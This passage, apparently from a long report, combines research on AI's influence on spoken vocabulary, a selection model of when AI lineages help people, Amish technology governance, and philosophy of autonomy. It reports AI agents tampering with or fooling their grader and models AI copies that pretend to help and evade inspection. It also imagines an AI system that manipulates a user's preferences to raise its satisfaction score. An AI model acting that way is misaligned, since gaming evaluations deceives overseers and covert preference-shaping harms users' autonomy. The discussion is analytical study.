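Spoken vocabulary gives the clearest measurement so far of AI's influence on culture. People who use a chatbot's words in unplanned conversation have probably absorbed them, whereas writers can simply paste them in. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), whose data have since been extended to April 2026, uses transcripts of 737,083 hours of unscripted podcast talk. It compares each word that ChatGPT uses especially often with a combination of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

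Between 13 and 18 months after the release, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve" in 44 percent more episodes than the comparison predicted, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 22 to 63 percent. The rise was about 30 percent on education and business podcasts, though the education figure narrowly missed statistical significance. Use of the word fell slightly on sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly, and only two clearly declined.

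The researchers also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms for each thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After the game and three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything unusual about the chatbot's vocabulary.

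Part of the change then reversed. Use of "delve" fell once the word became known as a sign of AI writing, and by early 2026 it was 15 percent below the predicted level on science and technology podcasts. OpenAI had also changed its models to use the word less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common. The fall is a small example of the corrective feedback that Jedlička finds missing from the gloomier accounts, but the feedback was limited because people corrected only the word they had learned to recognize.

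These results concern English-speaking podcasters and individual words. Rare words are hard to track in speech. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) searched similar podcasts for 34 words associated with AI and found no occurrences of some of them. The experiment tested memory over minutes, not months. Yakura and colleagues worry that a few AI systems could also narrow the range of ideas in circulation, but they did not measure ideas, and people who use the same words can still disagree. They did find a route by which one company's choices can reach many speakers, including some who have never used its product.

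### When selection favours helping people

People's best protection might be that AI systems depend on them in turn. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study when selection among AI systems would favour those that help people. It treats a family of AI systems, such as all copies of one company's model, as a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and release, lasting three months to a year. Lineages that leave more copies become more common, whether or not any system aims to spread.

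In each generation, a copy can either use all its resources to produce more copies or use a fraction c of them to help people. If the help makes people richer and they then buy more AI of every kind, all lineages benefit equally, including those that didn't help. The lineage that helped has fewer resources left for copying, so selection works against it. Helping can survive only if people reward the helpers in particular.

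Failures give people a chance to do this. With probability p, a generation suffers a shared failure, such as a loss of power or a fault in the software that all copies use. Copies then need someone to restore them. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they tell the two apart. A lineage may also be able to restore its own copies, and k is its capacity to do so divided by people's capacity.

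A lineage's numbers multiply from one generation to the next, so one near-total loss can cancel many good generations. Some helping can therefore pay, much as fire insurance does: it costs a little in normal times and brings rescue after a failure. The share of copies that help in the most successful lineage is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + k)/(2s − 1)

If the result is below zero, no copies help, and if it is above one, all do. The first term rises when failures are more common or the penalty for helping is smaller. The second rises when people restore unhelpful copies by mistake or when the lineage can restore itself. The table assumes a failure in 2 percent of generations and a penalty of 10 percent.

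| How accurately people reward helpers (s) | AI's capacity to restore itself, relative to people's (k) | Share of copies that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |

Under this formula, neither AI's dependence on people nor people's good judgement is enough on its own to sustain helping. With these numbers, helping disappears once AI's own capacity reaches about 20 percent of people's, even if people never make a mistake. It also disappears if people's accuracy falls to about 86 percent, even if AI cannot restore itself at all.

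People could also reward helpful systems in normal times, with extra computing power, data or money. If the reward makes up for what a copy loses by helping, every copy in the most successful lineage helps, even when AI can restore itself. If people can tell helpful copies from unhelpful ones with 90 percent accuracy, and helping takes 10 percent of what a copy normally produces for its own replication, the reward would have to equal 12.5 percent of that output. People could keep providing this reward only if their resources grew along with the AI economy.

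### How the protection can fade

Selection can weaken the dependence on people that makes helping them worthwhile for AI systems. An AI lineage can put resources into its own means of recovery instead of into helping people. Once the same resources give more protection that way, the model predicts a sudden switch from helping to self-reliance. Dependence can also weaken without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies and the AI population keeps growing, each copy is less likely to be restored and has less to gain from helping people.

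The people who give the rewards may stop as well. Checking which systems are really helpful takes effort, but everyone benefits from helpful systems whether or not they check. Careful rewarding is therefore a public good, and each person does better by leaving the work to others. If those who check get some extra benefit themselves, the practice can sustain itself, but only after enough people have joined. Below that number, the rewards are too weak to keep AI systems helpful, so checking brings too little benefit and more people give it up.

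Lo and Zhao treat careful rewarding as an inherited human trait, which would take many generations to decline. Customers and companies could abandon it within months for the same reasons. They could also avoid the problem in ways the model leaves out, for example by paying a public agency to do the checking and requiring everyone to share the cost.

Governments can use restrictions instead of rewards, for example by limiting how widely companies may copy systems judged harmful. In one of the paper's examples, helping reduces a copy's replication by 10 percent, pretending to help by 15 percent and escaping inspection by 20 percent, while inspectors misjudge one copy in ten. Genuine helpers then do best only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of a copy's replication. A weaker penalty leaves selfish copies ahead, while a stronger one favours pretenders, because inspectors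 sometimes punish honest helpers by mistake but never catch a successful pretender. In a real case from 2026, roughly 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

Even successful restrictions may have no lasting effect. They change which lineages are common, but once they end, selection again favours whichever lineages leave the most copies. If helping reduces the number of copies an AI leaves by 5 percent per generation, and people reward helpers no more than others, the ratio of helpful to selfish copies falls to about 8 percent of its starting value after 50 AI generations, or roughly one human generation. The decline can be much slower where people still reward helpers fairly accurately. In the paper's simulations of such cases, most copies were still helping after one human generation,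 and the population took between 12 and 45 human generations to approach its long-run level of helping. A government could mistake such a slow decline for a permanent change.

### What the model assumes

The insurance argument requires the copies in a lineage to act independently, so that some help while others do not. Copies that share software may well act alike. If they all did, a mixture would bring no advantage, and a lineage would do best by either always helping or never helping.

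The model also describes AI systems that do not plan. A capable system could foresee that people will reward helpers and change its behaviour before selection occurs, or try to influence the people who give the rewards. At present, companies decide which systems to copy, and they respond to profits and laws as well as failures. Nobody has measured how often shared failures occur, how accurately people would reward helpers, or how much AI can restore without people. The thresholds therefore show which conditions matter but do not forecast when AI will cross them.

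Lo and Zhao also assume that selfish AI activity reduces human population growth and helpful activity increases it. Under that assumption, selection may favour some helping, but too little for people to survive. In 52 percent of 1,000 simulations that had the same starting point and let AI restore itself, the human population reached lasting growth within ten generations. Whether it did so depended on the order in which failures happened. AI that could not restore itself at all could not drive people to extinction, because a shrinking human population could no longer rescue it after failures. This dependence protects people's survival but not their freedom, just as farmers who depend on their hens keep them alive in cages.

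### Dependence that is hard to remove

For dependence to protect self-determination, an institution must need something that people can refuse to give. A formal role can become empty. Every act of the British Parliament still requires the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. An official who approves whatever an AI system recommends would have as little power. Jurors have more, because a jury trial cannot reach a verdict without them and they can acquit against the wishes of the judge and the government. A law that takes effect only if voters approve it in a referendum depends on them in the same way. Parliament could abolish either arrangement, but it would have to do so openly.

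Other institutions could in principle work without people, but replacing those people would be expensive. Armies and police forces have always needed people who might refuse an order, and Kulveit and colleagues consider this one of the main limits on what governments can do to their citizens. Machines could remove that limit, so it lasts only while replacing soldiers and officers remains expensive or illegal. The Lo and Zhao model suggests a similar role for the people who repair power stations, data centres and computer hardware. As long as AI systems cannot recover from failures without them, these workers have some leverage, provided that they can withhold their cooperation.

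Protections that keep people involved are most likely to last if they are hard to remove and, just as important, sacrifice little. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a safeguard sacrifices, the more companies and countries gain by getting around it. A rule that people must do all accounting by hand would put a country at a constant disadvantage, and its government would soon be under pressure to drop it. Juries and referendums are a small burden by comparison. Lasting protections also work only while enough people still have the skills to do their part.

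## The Amish and the choice of technologies

The Amish are Christians who live mainly in rural North America, travel by horse and buggy, and decide congregation by congregation which technologies their members may own. Their churches grew out of the Anabaptist movement of sixteenth-century Europe, whose followers wanted a simple life apart from the wider world. The Amish trade with an industrial economy, and many run businesses in it, yet their numbers are rising fast. *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), from Elizabethtown College's Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies, estimates the Amish population at 421,200 adults and children in June 2026, 32 percent more than in 2017. It reports that the population doubles about every 20 years, though at the latest year's growth rate of 2.5 percent, doubling would take 28 years.

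### How a church district decides

A church district is a congregation of about 20 to 40 households. Its rules, the Ordnung (German for "order"), cover clothing, leisure and technology. Members pass them on by practice and word of mouth and rarely write them down, according to Elizabethtown College. The Old Order Amish, the main traditional branch, forbid members to own cars, televisions or personal computers, or to connect to public power lines.

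Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015) describes how these rules change. Twice a year, before communion, the members of a district review the Ordnung. Every baptized man and woman has an equal vote, although only men can be leaders. The bishop cannot decide for the church, but he manages the agenda, so he can put off approving something new or ignore it as it spreads. Those who want a change have to make the case for it.

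People often start using a technology before the church has discussed it. Jameson Wetmore, who studies how societies take up technologies, gave UnHerd the example of a man who tires of axes and buys a chainsaw. His neighbours may look at him sternly, but no rule forbids it. At the next review, members discuss whether they want chainsaws in their community. Such trials can last months or years, and the district may then accept the device or ask people to give it up. Members can therefore judge a technology by its effects on people they know, though some of them may already rely on it by then.

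When Amish churches discuss a device, they care less about its efficiency than about whether it would make people independent of one another. Nolt says this is why many churches distinguish between using a technology and owning it. An Amish shopkeeper may rent a building with electric lights but not install them at home. The rules are strictest in schools, which mostly have only a clock, a stove and a hand pump, so children get the most protection. The rules become looser at home, then in workshops, and are loosest on distant building sites.

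### Telephones, cars and the electricity grid

In the early 1900s, Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones at home. Gossip over the lines led to quarrels, and in 1910 the families disconnected their phones together. The church objected that callers could not see each other's faces, dress or body language. But phones were sometimes useful, so families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. Businesspeople later moved phones closer to their shops, and some still advertise a half-hour in the early morning as the best time to call.

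The Amish disconnected their phones together, which mattered because a family that gave up its phone alone would have missed whatever its neighbours arranged by phone. They had a regular meeting where they could make such choices as a community. By contrast, the shoppers whose separate choices ended the use of cash in their town were never asked to choose as a town.

Most Amish districts let members ride in cars but not own them. Elizabethtown College reports that the Amish fear cars would pull the community apart. Horses tire, which keeps work and visits within a few miles of home. Someone who has to hire a driver can still get to a hospital or a distant job, but is less likely to go out every evening.

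The Amish objection to grid electricity is that it settles too many questions at once. Nolt explains that a house with a socket in every room is ready for any device, so the household has in effect already decided to accept new ones. Amish families who use batteries, bottled gas or compressed air have to arrange power separately for each device they want. Carpenters run their tools on compressed air from diesel engines, but one minister joked that no Amish person had yet worked out how to run a television on it, according to a researcher whose work Peaceful Societies summarizes.

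Mobile phones were harder for Amish churches to classify. Building contractors began using them in the early 1990s on sites without landlines, and many churches might have accepted them as another kind of business phone. Then phones gained cameras, text messaging and, after 2007, fast internet access. In 2014 an Amish businessman who had given up his own phone told young people in Lancaster that the internet had brought no new temptations, but that a phone let people face the old ones alone and unseen. He thought people needed others' advice to make good choices consistently, and a private device hid the choices that others might have advised them on.

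Some districts found substitutes for mobile phones. In parts of Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania, members exchanged their mobile phones for wireless boxes that carry calls but no texts, video or internet. Ems, who spent three years studying Amish settlements, describes in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* a "black-box phone" for the roughly 100 building crews that left one settlement each day. It is a landline phone connected to the mobile network and powered by a vehicle's cigarette lighter. The makers deliberately kept it bulky. A crew shares it, and everyone nearby can hear the call.

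### Computers and chatbots

Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite (a group related to the Amish), has sold computers for Amish and Mennonite businesses since 2004. The computers have word processing, spreadsheets, accounts and design software, but no internet connection, games or music, and buyers cannot add programs. In The Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (2026), Hoover guesses that he sells about 400 a year. Some communities banned the machines as too close to ordinary computers. More often, communities adopted them, grew dissatisfied with the limits, built their own versions and "eventually drifted into the internet world". A restricted substitute can therefore delay the adoption of a technology or lead to it.

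Practice also differs from the rules. Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones although their church forbade it, including a minister with a smartphone and a Facebook account. She interprets this as freedom to adapt tools to one's work, within limits that families and churches discuss. Hoover sees loopholes, and expects smartphones to cause "a big split" among the Lancaster Amish. Both may be right about different people, but phones are easy to hide, and a district can only review what its members know about.

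The best account of Amish AI use is Erik German's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), for which he visited one extended family in Holmes County, Ohio, for New York Magazine. The family's church bans smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, solar power and internet access through a religious filter. The men use chatbots for emails, contracts and spreadsheets. Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people, says in Harrison Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that he would have to close his business if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. His cousin John values having no chatbot at home: "So the times when I'm vulnerable it's not at my fingertips."

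That boundary depends on the device, but people can reach a chatbot through different devices. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* recounts how another relative, Lewis, called ChatGPT from his flip phone when he had no computer nearby. A church that approved flip phones because they could only carry conversations had no reason to expect that people might use them to talk to a machine. Daniel Wengerd, a minister, also used ChatGPT to write his wife a Valentine's note, so the technology has already reached family life.

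Few Amish people have tried generative AI. The historian Marcus Yoder estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access and that under 10 percent of those with access have tried generative AI, which is at most 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000. Reports of Amish AI use rely on a few enthusiastic businessmen, and it is too early to know how their districts will judge the effects.

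### Why the community lasts

Amish couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of the children join the church as young adults. Even at those minimums, each couple adds 4.25 new members, so numbers roughly double in a generation. Ignoring early deaths and people who never have children, the population would hold steady even if only 40 percent joined, so growth alone is poor evidence that nearly everyone is content to stay.

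Other arrangements make staying easier. Amish schools teach children mostly among other Amish children, and small local businesses let adults avoid factory jobs outside the community. Members also support one another in old age and hardship. Congress exempted groups like the Amish from social security taxes on condition that they provide for their own dependants. People who dislike their district's rules do not always have to leave the Amish, because each of the 3,285 districts has its own rules. In the year to June 2026 the Amish founded 43 new settlements, and a common reason for founding one is to resolve a church conflict.

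Research on other societies suggests when customs tend to last. The economists Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021), tested the idea that following one's parents works best when conditions stay the same. Suppose a farmer can copy her parents' planting date or use three sacks of grain to find a better one. If the climate has changed since their time, she loses ten sacks by keeping the old date. Copying is better on average if the chance of such a change is below 30 percent.

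Giuliano and Nunn measured how much average temperature varied from one 20-year generation to the next, between the years 500 and 1900, where each population's ancestors lived. Populations whose ancestors lived in more variable climates attach less importance to tradition today, and their customs have persisted less. The pattern holds across countries, ethnic groups and the descendants of immigrants.

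If the same reasoning applies to technology, people whose surroundings AI changes every few years would have good reason to rely less on what their parents taught them, and customs could fade without anyone attacking them. The study cannot establish this, since it concerns climate over many centuries and the populations may differ in other ways. The fading of a custom is also not always a loss, because people may drop one that no longer helps them. But the finding suggests one reason why Amish customs survive in a fast-changing economy, which is that the Amish slow change in their own surroundings and so keep much of what parents know useful to their children.

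### Schooling and shunning

The Amish also resist outside influence by shaping their own members, beginning in childhood. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with three parents whom Wisconsin had fined $5 each for keeping children of 14 and 15 out of school after the eighth grade, when state law required attendance until 16. The Court accepted that high school would expose Amish teenagers to competitive and worldly values in the years when they learn Amish work and prepare for baptism. John Hostetler, an expert on the Amish, had testified that compulsory high school would ultimately destroy their community. The Court also thought one or two more years of school would add little for children who were learning a trade in a self-supporting community.

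Wisconsin argued that some of the children would leave the community and need the education. The majority called this "highly speculative" because the trial record contained no specific evidence that people left. According to Morgan (1986), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*, Justice White, who agreed with the result, pointed out that many did leave and had to earn a living like everyone else. At present retention rates, up to 15% of children do not join. Justice Douglas, dissenting in part, objected that the Court had weighed the parents' rights against the state's but neglected the children's. Foster (2009), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*, notes that three other justices explicitly disagreed with him.

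Defenders of the Amish can say that no upbringing is neutral. A high school also shapes its pupils, and a teenager who attends one may never acquire the skills and habits of Amish life. Very few outsiders join the Amish, so growing up among them is almost the only way to have that life as an option. This is a good argument for letting the community raise its own children, but a weaker one for ending their schooling at 14. If Hostetler was right, the community lasts partly because teenagers see little of the alternatives before they choose, and those who later leave are at a disadvantage because of the schooling they missed.

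Young people choose baptism for themselves, usually in late adolescence, and those who leave before it have broken no vow. Leaving afterwards has far worse consequences, because most stricter churches shun members who leave. This can mean losing the company of family and friends, and Ems calls the effects potentially devastating. Without some penalty, an agreement such as the one to disconnect the telephones might soon fail. But Amish Heritage's *Who are the New Order Amish?*, by a former member, reports that the New Order churches, which separated from the Old Order in the 1960s, do not shun people who leave, so Amish life does not strictly require shunning.

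Social pressure can also silence people with serious complaints. ABC News' *As multiple sex abuse cases hit Amish country, women urge leaders* (2026) reports that two girls whose abuser went to prison told the court that their Amish community had rejected them for speaking up. At a meeting in Millersburg, Ohio, Katie Troyer, who is Amish, told more than 100 others that church leaders often make things worse for victims who come forward. She and other women are trying to change the community from within. They can vote on telephones, but the all-male leadership decides which complaints to take seriously. A member who cannot safely accuse a leader has little say in how she lives.

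### Who leaves

People who leave the Amish may differ from those who stay, in which case leaving is a form of selection. The clearest effect is on the community's decisions. Suppose 40 of a district's 100 members want looser rules and 15 of those 40 leave. Supporters of change then fall from 40 percent to 29 percent of the vote, although nobody has changed their mind. The community also looks more contented than it would if they had stayed.

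Some evidence suggests that people leave because of their views. Christianity Today reported on a religious dispute in Lancaster in which 35 to 60 families with evangelical beliefs had left the Old Order or were considering it. Bishops there traditionally expel outspoken members before the twice-yearly communion, when members also review the rules, so dissenters can lose their vote just before the review.

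Leaving could also change the community's inherited temperament, since people who leave usually raise their children elsewhere. If the 15 percent of young people least inclined to conform always left, the strength of selection for conformity would be about 0.27, more than ten times that for ear diameter in early maize. With a heritability of 0.3, average conformity would rise by one standard deviation in about 12 generations. But people also leave over marriage, work, belief or mistreatment. If the correlation between conformity and staying were only 0.2, the same change would take about 60 generations, or some 1,700 years. Researchers can't tell from retention figures which estimate is closer to the truth. They would have to measure young people's temperament before they decide whether to stay, then follow both groups.

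Comparing Amish churches can't isolate the effect of technology, because the churches differ in several ways at once. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, most New Order groups keep a smaller share of their young people than the Old Order does, but one group that is liberal about technology and conservative in religion and dress keeps about the same share. If that is right, strict limits on technology are not essential to keeping young people, though they may still affect the kind of life those people lead together.

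Leaving the Amish does not always undo what the community taught. *She left Amish life. Now millions watch her cook in Amish dress* (Murphy, 2026) profiles Lovina Zook, who fled the Amish and now reinterprets their traditions online, using technology once forbidden to her.

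## When a changed preference is still a person's own

Most young people who grow up Amish choose to join the church, and they judge that choice by values their upbringing gave them. An AI system that reshaped people thoroughly enough could lead them to approve of their own changes in the same way. Suppose Nora is 40, runs a choir and argues about local politics. An AI system manages her money, work and social life, and its operator scores it on how satisfied she is. Over ten years, the system praises her whenever she leaves a decision to it and makes her other activities slightly harder to keep up, until she drops them. At 50 she is healthy, comfortable and cheerful. She reads the full record of how she changed and is glad it happened.

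Caged hens still want to do things the cage prevents, and their frustration is evidence that the cage is bad for them. Nora's case lacks this evidence because she has no frustrated wants left. If all that matters is that people get what they want, changing her wants to fit the system's care is as good as changing the care to fit her wants. One reply is that her new wants are not really hers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as living by reasons and motives that are one's own, not the product of manipulative or distorting outside forces. Autonomy differs from freedom, the ability to act on one's desires, because it concerns where those desires come from and whether they are authentic. According to the encyclopedia, any theory of basic autonomy must count most adults as autonomous, because a theory that excluded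 them would give other people an excuse to run their lives.

### Approving of one's own desires

In Harry Frankfurt's influential 1971 account, freedom of the will depends on whether people want to be moved by the desires they act on. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) gives the example of someone who wants to exercise and also wants to relax. These are first-order desires, which are desires to do something. If the person wants to be moved by the desire to exercise, that is a second-order desire, which is a desire about another desire. The person acts freely if they act on the desire they wanted to be moved by.

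This account distinguishes two kinds of addict. An unwilling addict takes the drug while wanting to resist the craving. A willing addict wants the craving and, according to *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do whatever was necessary to restore it if a desire to abstain ever became stronger. Nora is like the willing addict because the system changed what she approves of as well as her habits, so on this account she counts as free. If it had changed only her habits, she might have wished to be rid of them, and then she would not have counted as free.

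*It's Easy Being Free* considers a woman whose desires about what to do conflict with her desires about what to want. Therapy could resolve the conflict by changing what she wants to do. An AI system that shapes preferences could instead change what she wants to want. If freedom requires only that the two levels of desire agree, both methods would make her equally free.

Cyr retells a more violent case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Beth was self-centred and somewhat cruel at school, and she worked for years to become kind. One night a team of psychologists erases her values and gives her those of Chuck, who enjoys cruelty. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, has no reservations when she reflects on it, and does it. She meets Frankfurt's conditions, and Frankfurt accepted that someone else could be responsible for a person having a free will. But many people find it hard to believe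 that Beth acts freely.

Requiring a third-order desire that approves of the second-order one would not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that manipulation can taint people's judgements about themselves as easily as their ordinary desires, so each level would need another to check it, without end.

### Accepting how a desire arose

John Christman's answer was to add the person's history. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes his 1991 version, in which a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. Their self-reflection must also be uninhibited, minimally rational and free of self-deception. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) quotes a later version for values and commitments. It requires that a person who reflected at length on how a value arose would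 not feel alienated from it, meaning they could still accept it as part of their life story.

This condition rules out changes that depend on secrecy. If the record had horrified Nora, her contentment would not have been autonomous. It did not horrify her, because the system had also changed how she judges such things. Whether her contentment is autonomous then depends on whether her reflection counts as distorted. If reflection is distorted whenever somebody else has changed a person's standards, Nora's contentment is not her own, but neither are the values of anyone whose parents taught them what to care about.

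Quante finds a further ambiguity in how much alienation it takes to rule out autonomy. The condition is too weak if only deep alienation counts, but if mild alienation counts too, it is about as demanding as the wholehearted approval that Christman wanted to avoid requiring. Christman conceded in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993) that accidental factors can affect what someone would have thought on reflection. He also pointed out that a person might love playing the piano but hate their crotchety teacher's methods, so objecting to how one acquired something does not always mean rejecting it.

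In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster approached the problem through adaptive preferences. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster contrasted this unconscious adjustment with deliberate character planning, as when a Stoic trains himself not to want what he cannot have. In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, Colburn (2011) argues that the fox's adjustment undermines autonomy because it works through covert influence, by which he means that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour if it knew it thought so only because they were out of reach.

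Nora knows the explanation and keeps the preference, so the influence on her is no longer covert in this sense. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, also argues that Colburn fails to show that covert influence is bad in itself. Someone might love hill walking because their home town had no swimming pool, never realize this, and be no worse off.

Elster suggested another test for adaptive preferences. They tend to reverse when the missing option returns, whereas preferences that come from learning do not. This test works for people who have merely resigned themselves to something. But if Nora's choir started again and she stayed at home, her preference would look like the result of learning. The test therefore becomes less reliable as the reshaping becomes more permanent.

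### Options and unchecked power

Two other accounts depend less on the person's state of mind. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), held that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options, suitable mental abilities, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food, who can choose only trivial things, such as when to sleep. The man's life would lack autonomy even if he came to like the pit.

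Nora may be in a comfortable version of the pit if she can choose her meals and films but not who manages her money. A shaper could formally meet Raz's requirement of options by leaving other options open and removing only her wish to use them. Choirs would still meet and banks would still take customers. But the requirement might not be met in practice, because after ten years without making decisions she may lack the skill to live any other way.

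In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit defined freedom as the absence of domination. A person is dominated if someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that someone never does. An enslaved person with a kind master is therefore still unfree. In a later discussion of Isaiah Berlin, Pettit added that a prisoner does not become free by ceasing to want to leave, and that for the same reason nobody becomes free by charming whoever has power over them.

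Nora's contentment does not help satisfy Pettit's condition, because the operator could change the system's goal tomorrow and she could do nothing about it. Of these accounts, Pettit's is the hardest for a shaper to satisfy by changing one person's mind. But we cannot use it to determine which of her preferences are her own, since someone could dominate her without ever changing her. Shaping could also defeat the condition on a larger scale. If the same system has made all the voters and regulators who are supposed to check the operator content, they will have the power to do so but won't use it.

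### If every preference comes from outside

Parents, teachers, friends and advertisers shape everyone's preferences, so it can seem arbitrary to object when an AI system does it. Cyr develops this argument from Greg Egan's story "Reasons to Be Cheerful". After brain damage, the narrator, Mark, receives an implant based on the brains of 4,000 dead men and uses software to choose what he enjoys. He worries that his tastes are not his own, then decides that everyone is in the same position, because they too have to make a life out of what millions of ancestors left them. Cyr concludes that people must be able to act freely from a character they did not choose, since nobody controls the character they start with, and this would mean that even Beth may be free.

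Some philosophers try to avoid this conclusion by saying that a desire is a person's own only if it has the right origins. According to *Autonomy and History*, Mikhail Valdman thinks origins are irrelevant, and that a desire becomes a person's own when they deliberately decide that it is worth keeping and acting on. *Autonomy and History* objects that both requirements are too demanding, since many autonomous desires meet neither. For example, few people have deliberated about whether to keep loving their brother.

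Cyr's argument shows that a preference isn't alien merely because it came from outside, but not that all outside causes are equally acceptable. A baby has no values to override and will get some from whoever raises it, while Nora at 40 already had values that nobody needed to replace. Even if she acts freely now, the system may still have wronged her, just as a surgeon who operates without consent wrongs a patient who recovers fully and is pleased with the result.

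*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* distinguishes two explanations of why manipulation affects responsibility. Either it bypasses people's capacity to control their own mental lives, or it involves a manipulator. If a brain tumour had changed Beth in the same way, she would be no more responsible under the first explanation, but she might be more responsible under the second. The first is more useful for AI, because a recommender system can change people without anyone intending it. Bypassing is a matter of degree, though. Implanted values bypass reflection completely, while years of well-timed praise only make reflection less likely.

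### Education, therapy and addiction

People accept some deliberate changes to what others want and condemn others. The table compares three familiar cases with Nora's.

| Case | Is the method open? | Does the shaper gain from the change itself? | Can the person get an independent view? | Can the person reject the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to read at school | Yes, once the child is old enough to understand | Little | Yes, from family and books | Not the skill, but anything they read |
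| Therapy for a phobia | Yes | No, a cured client leaves | Yes, from another therapist | Yes |
| Smoking | Tobacco companies long hid the risks | Yes, from the craving | Yes | With difficulty |
| Nora's ten years | Only afterwards | Yes, through its score | Rarely, since she has dropped her friends | Perhaps, but she has lost the practice |

Hiding how a preference is being changed is a bad sign because it keeps people from objecting in time. A teacher can say, "I am reading you this so that you will come to like poetry," and the reading may still work. But openness is not enough, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery were no better protected when they knew their advice came from an AI.

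A change isn't harmful just because the shaper gains from it. A piano teacher earns more if pupils come to love the piano. But the shaper's gain can affect how much we can infer from the person's approval. Suppose a change is equally likely to be good or bad for someone, and that people approve of 90 percent of good changes and 30 percent of bad ones. Approval then raises the probability that the change was good from 50 to 75 percent. If the shaper has an influence incentive and can get approval 95 percent of the time whether the change is good or bad, the probability stays at 50 percent. Nora's gladness is therefore not evidence that the system either helped or harmed her.

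One-sided knowledge is common. Doctors and teachers, for example, know more than the people they serve. But patients can get a second opinion from someone with similar knowledge and no stake in the first doctor's advice. Scale matters because it can remove this kind of independent check. Parents shape their children at least as deeply as any AI system, but they do it in millions of different ways, so children who grow up differently can compare their experiences. If one system shaped everybody in the same direction, people would have nobody with a different upbringing to compare themselves with.

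Whether a change can be reversed matters less than it seems. Nobody can choose to unlearn reading, yet reading gives children access to books that criticize their school. Nora can in theory return to her old life, but she has become worse at judging whether she should. *Autonomy, ethical*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an approach in which autonomy requires the capacity to change one's values in light of objective considerations. Education at its best strengthens that capacity and addiction weakens it, whatever the person ends up wanting.

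### The earlier self and the later one

Nora is glad at 50 of a life that would have appalled her at 40. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it love it, but they say you can't understand what it is like until you try. So you can't use your present preferences to judge the experience. You also can't simply trust the preferences you would have afterwards, because becoming a vampire would produce them. Paul suggests that people facing this kind of choice, such as whether to have a child, can decide based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

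That may suit would-be parents, who can meet many people with and without children. It helps people less when an AI system can shape their preferences, because curiosity could justify trying almost any change once, and a single trial may make the change permanent.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that people weigh up the values of their past, present and future selves. In a simplified example, Nora at 40 scores her old life at 8 and life in the system's care at 2. If she keeps her old life, she will still give it 8 at 50. If she accepts the care, she will give it 9. When the earlier self has a share w of the weight, the value of the care is

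2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

This is higher than 8 only if w is below one-seventh. But if a system could make the later Nora ecstatic, with a score of 20, the value would rise to 20 − 18w, and the care would be the better option whenever w was below two-thirds. Weighing the selves makes the conflict explicit, but a shaper who controls how strongly the later self feels can still change the result.

Always siding with the earlier self would avoid this problem but create the opposite one. Someone brought up to despise their neighbours might never be allowed to outgrow it, just as Charlie's therapy chatbot held him to his old patterns of thought. In the comparison of eight objectives described earlier, Carroll and colleagues found no general rule that avoids both errors.

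### Checking for a bias towards today's values

People tend to favour what they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable service and one with cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2 percent preferred to keep their service and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper one. In the second, 58.3 percent preferred to keep theirs and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable, more expensive one.

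Bostrom and Ord's test is for people who think that raising some quantity, such as human intelligence in their example, would have bad consequences. These people should consider whether lowering it would also be bad. If they think so, they are claiming that the present level happens to be better than anything slightly above or below it. That is unlikely for a quantity that could take many values, so they need to explain why. Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good explanations, such as the burden of changing over, a large risk, or evolution having already found the best value, as with the size of the heart relative to the body.

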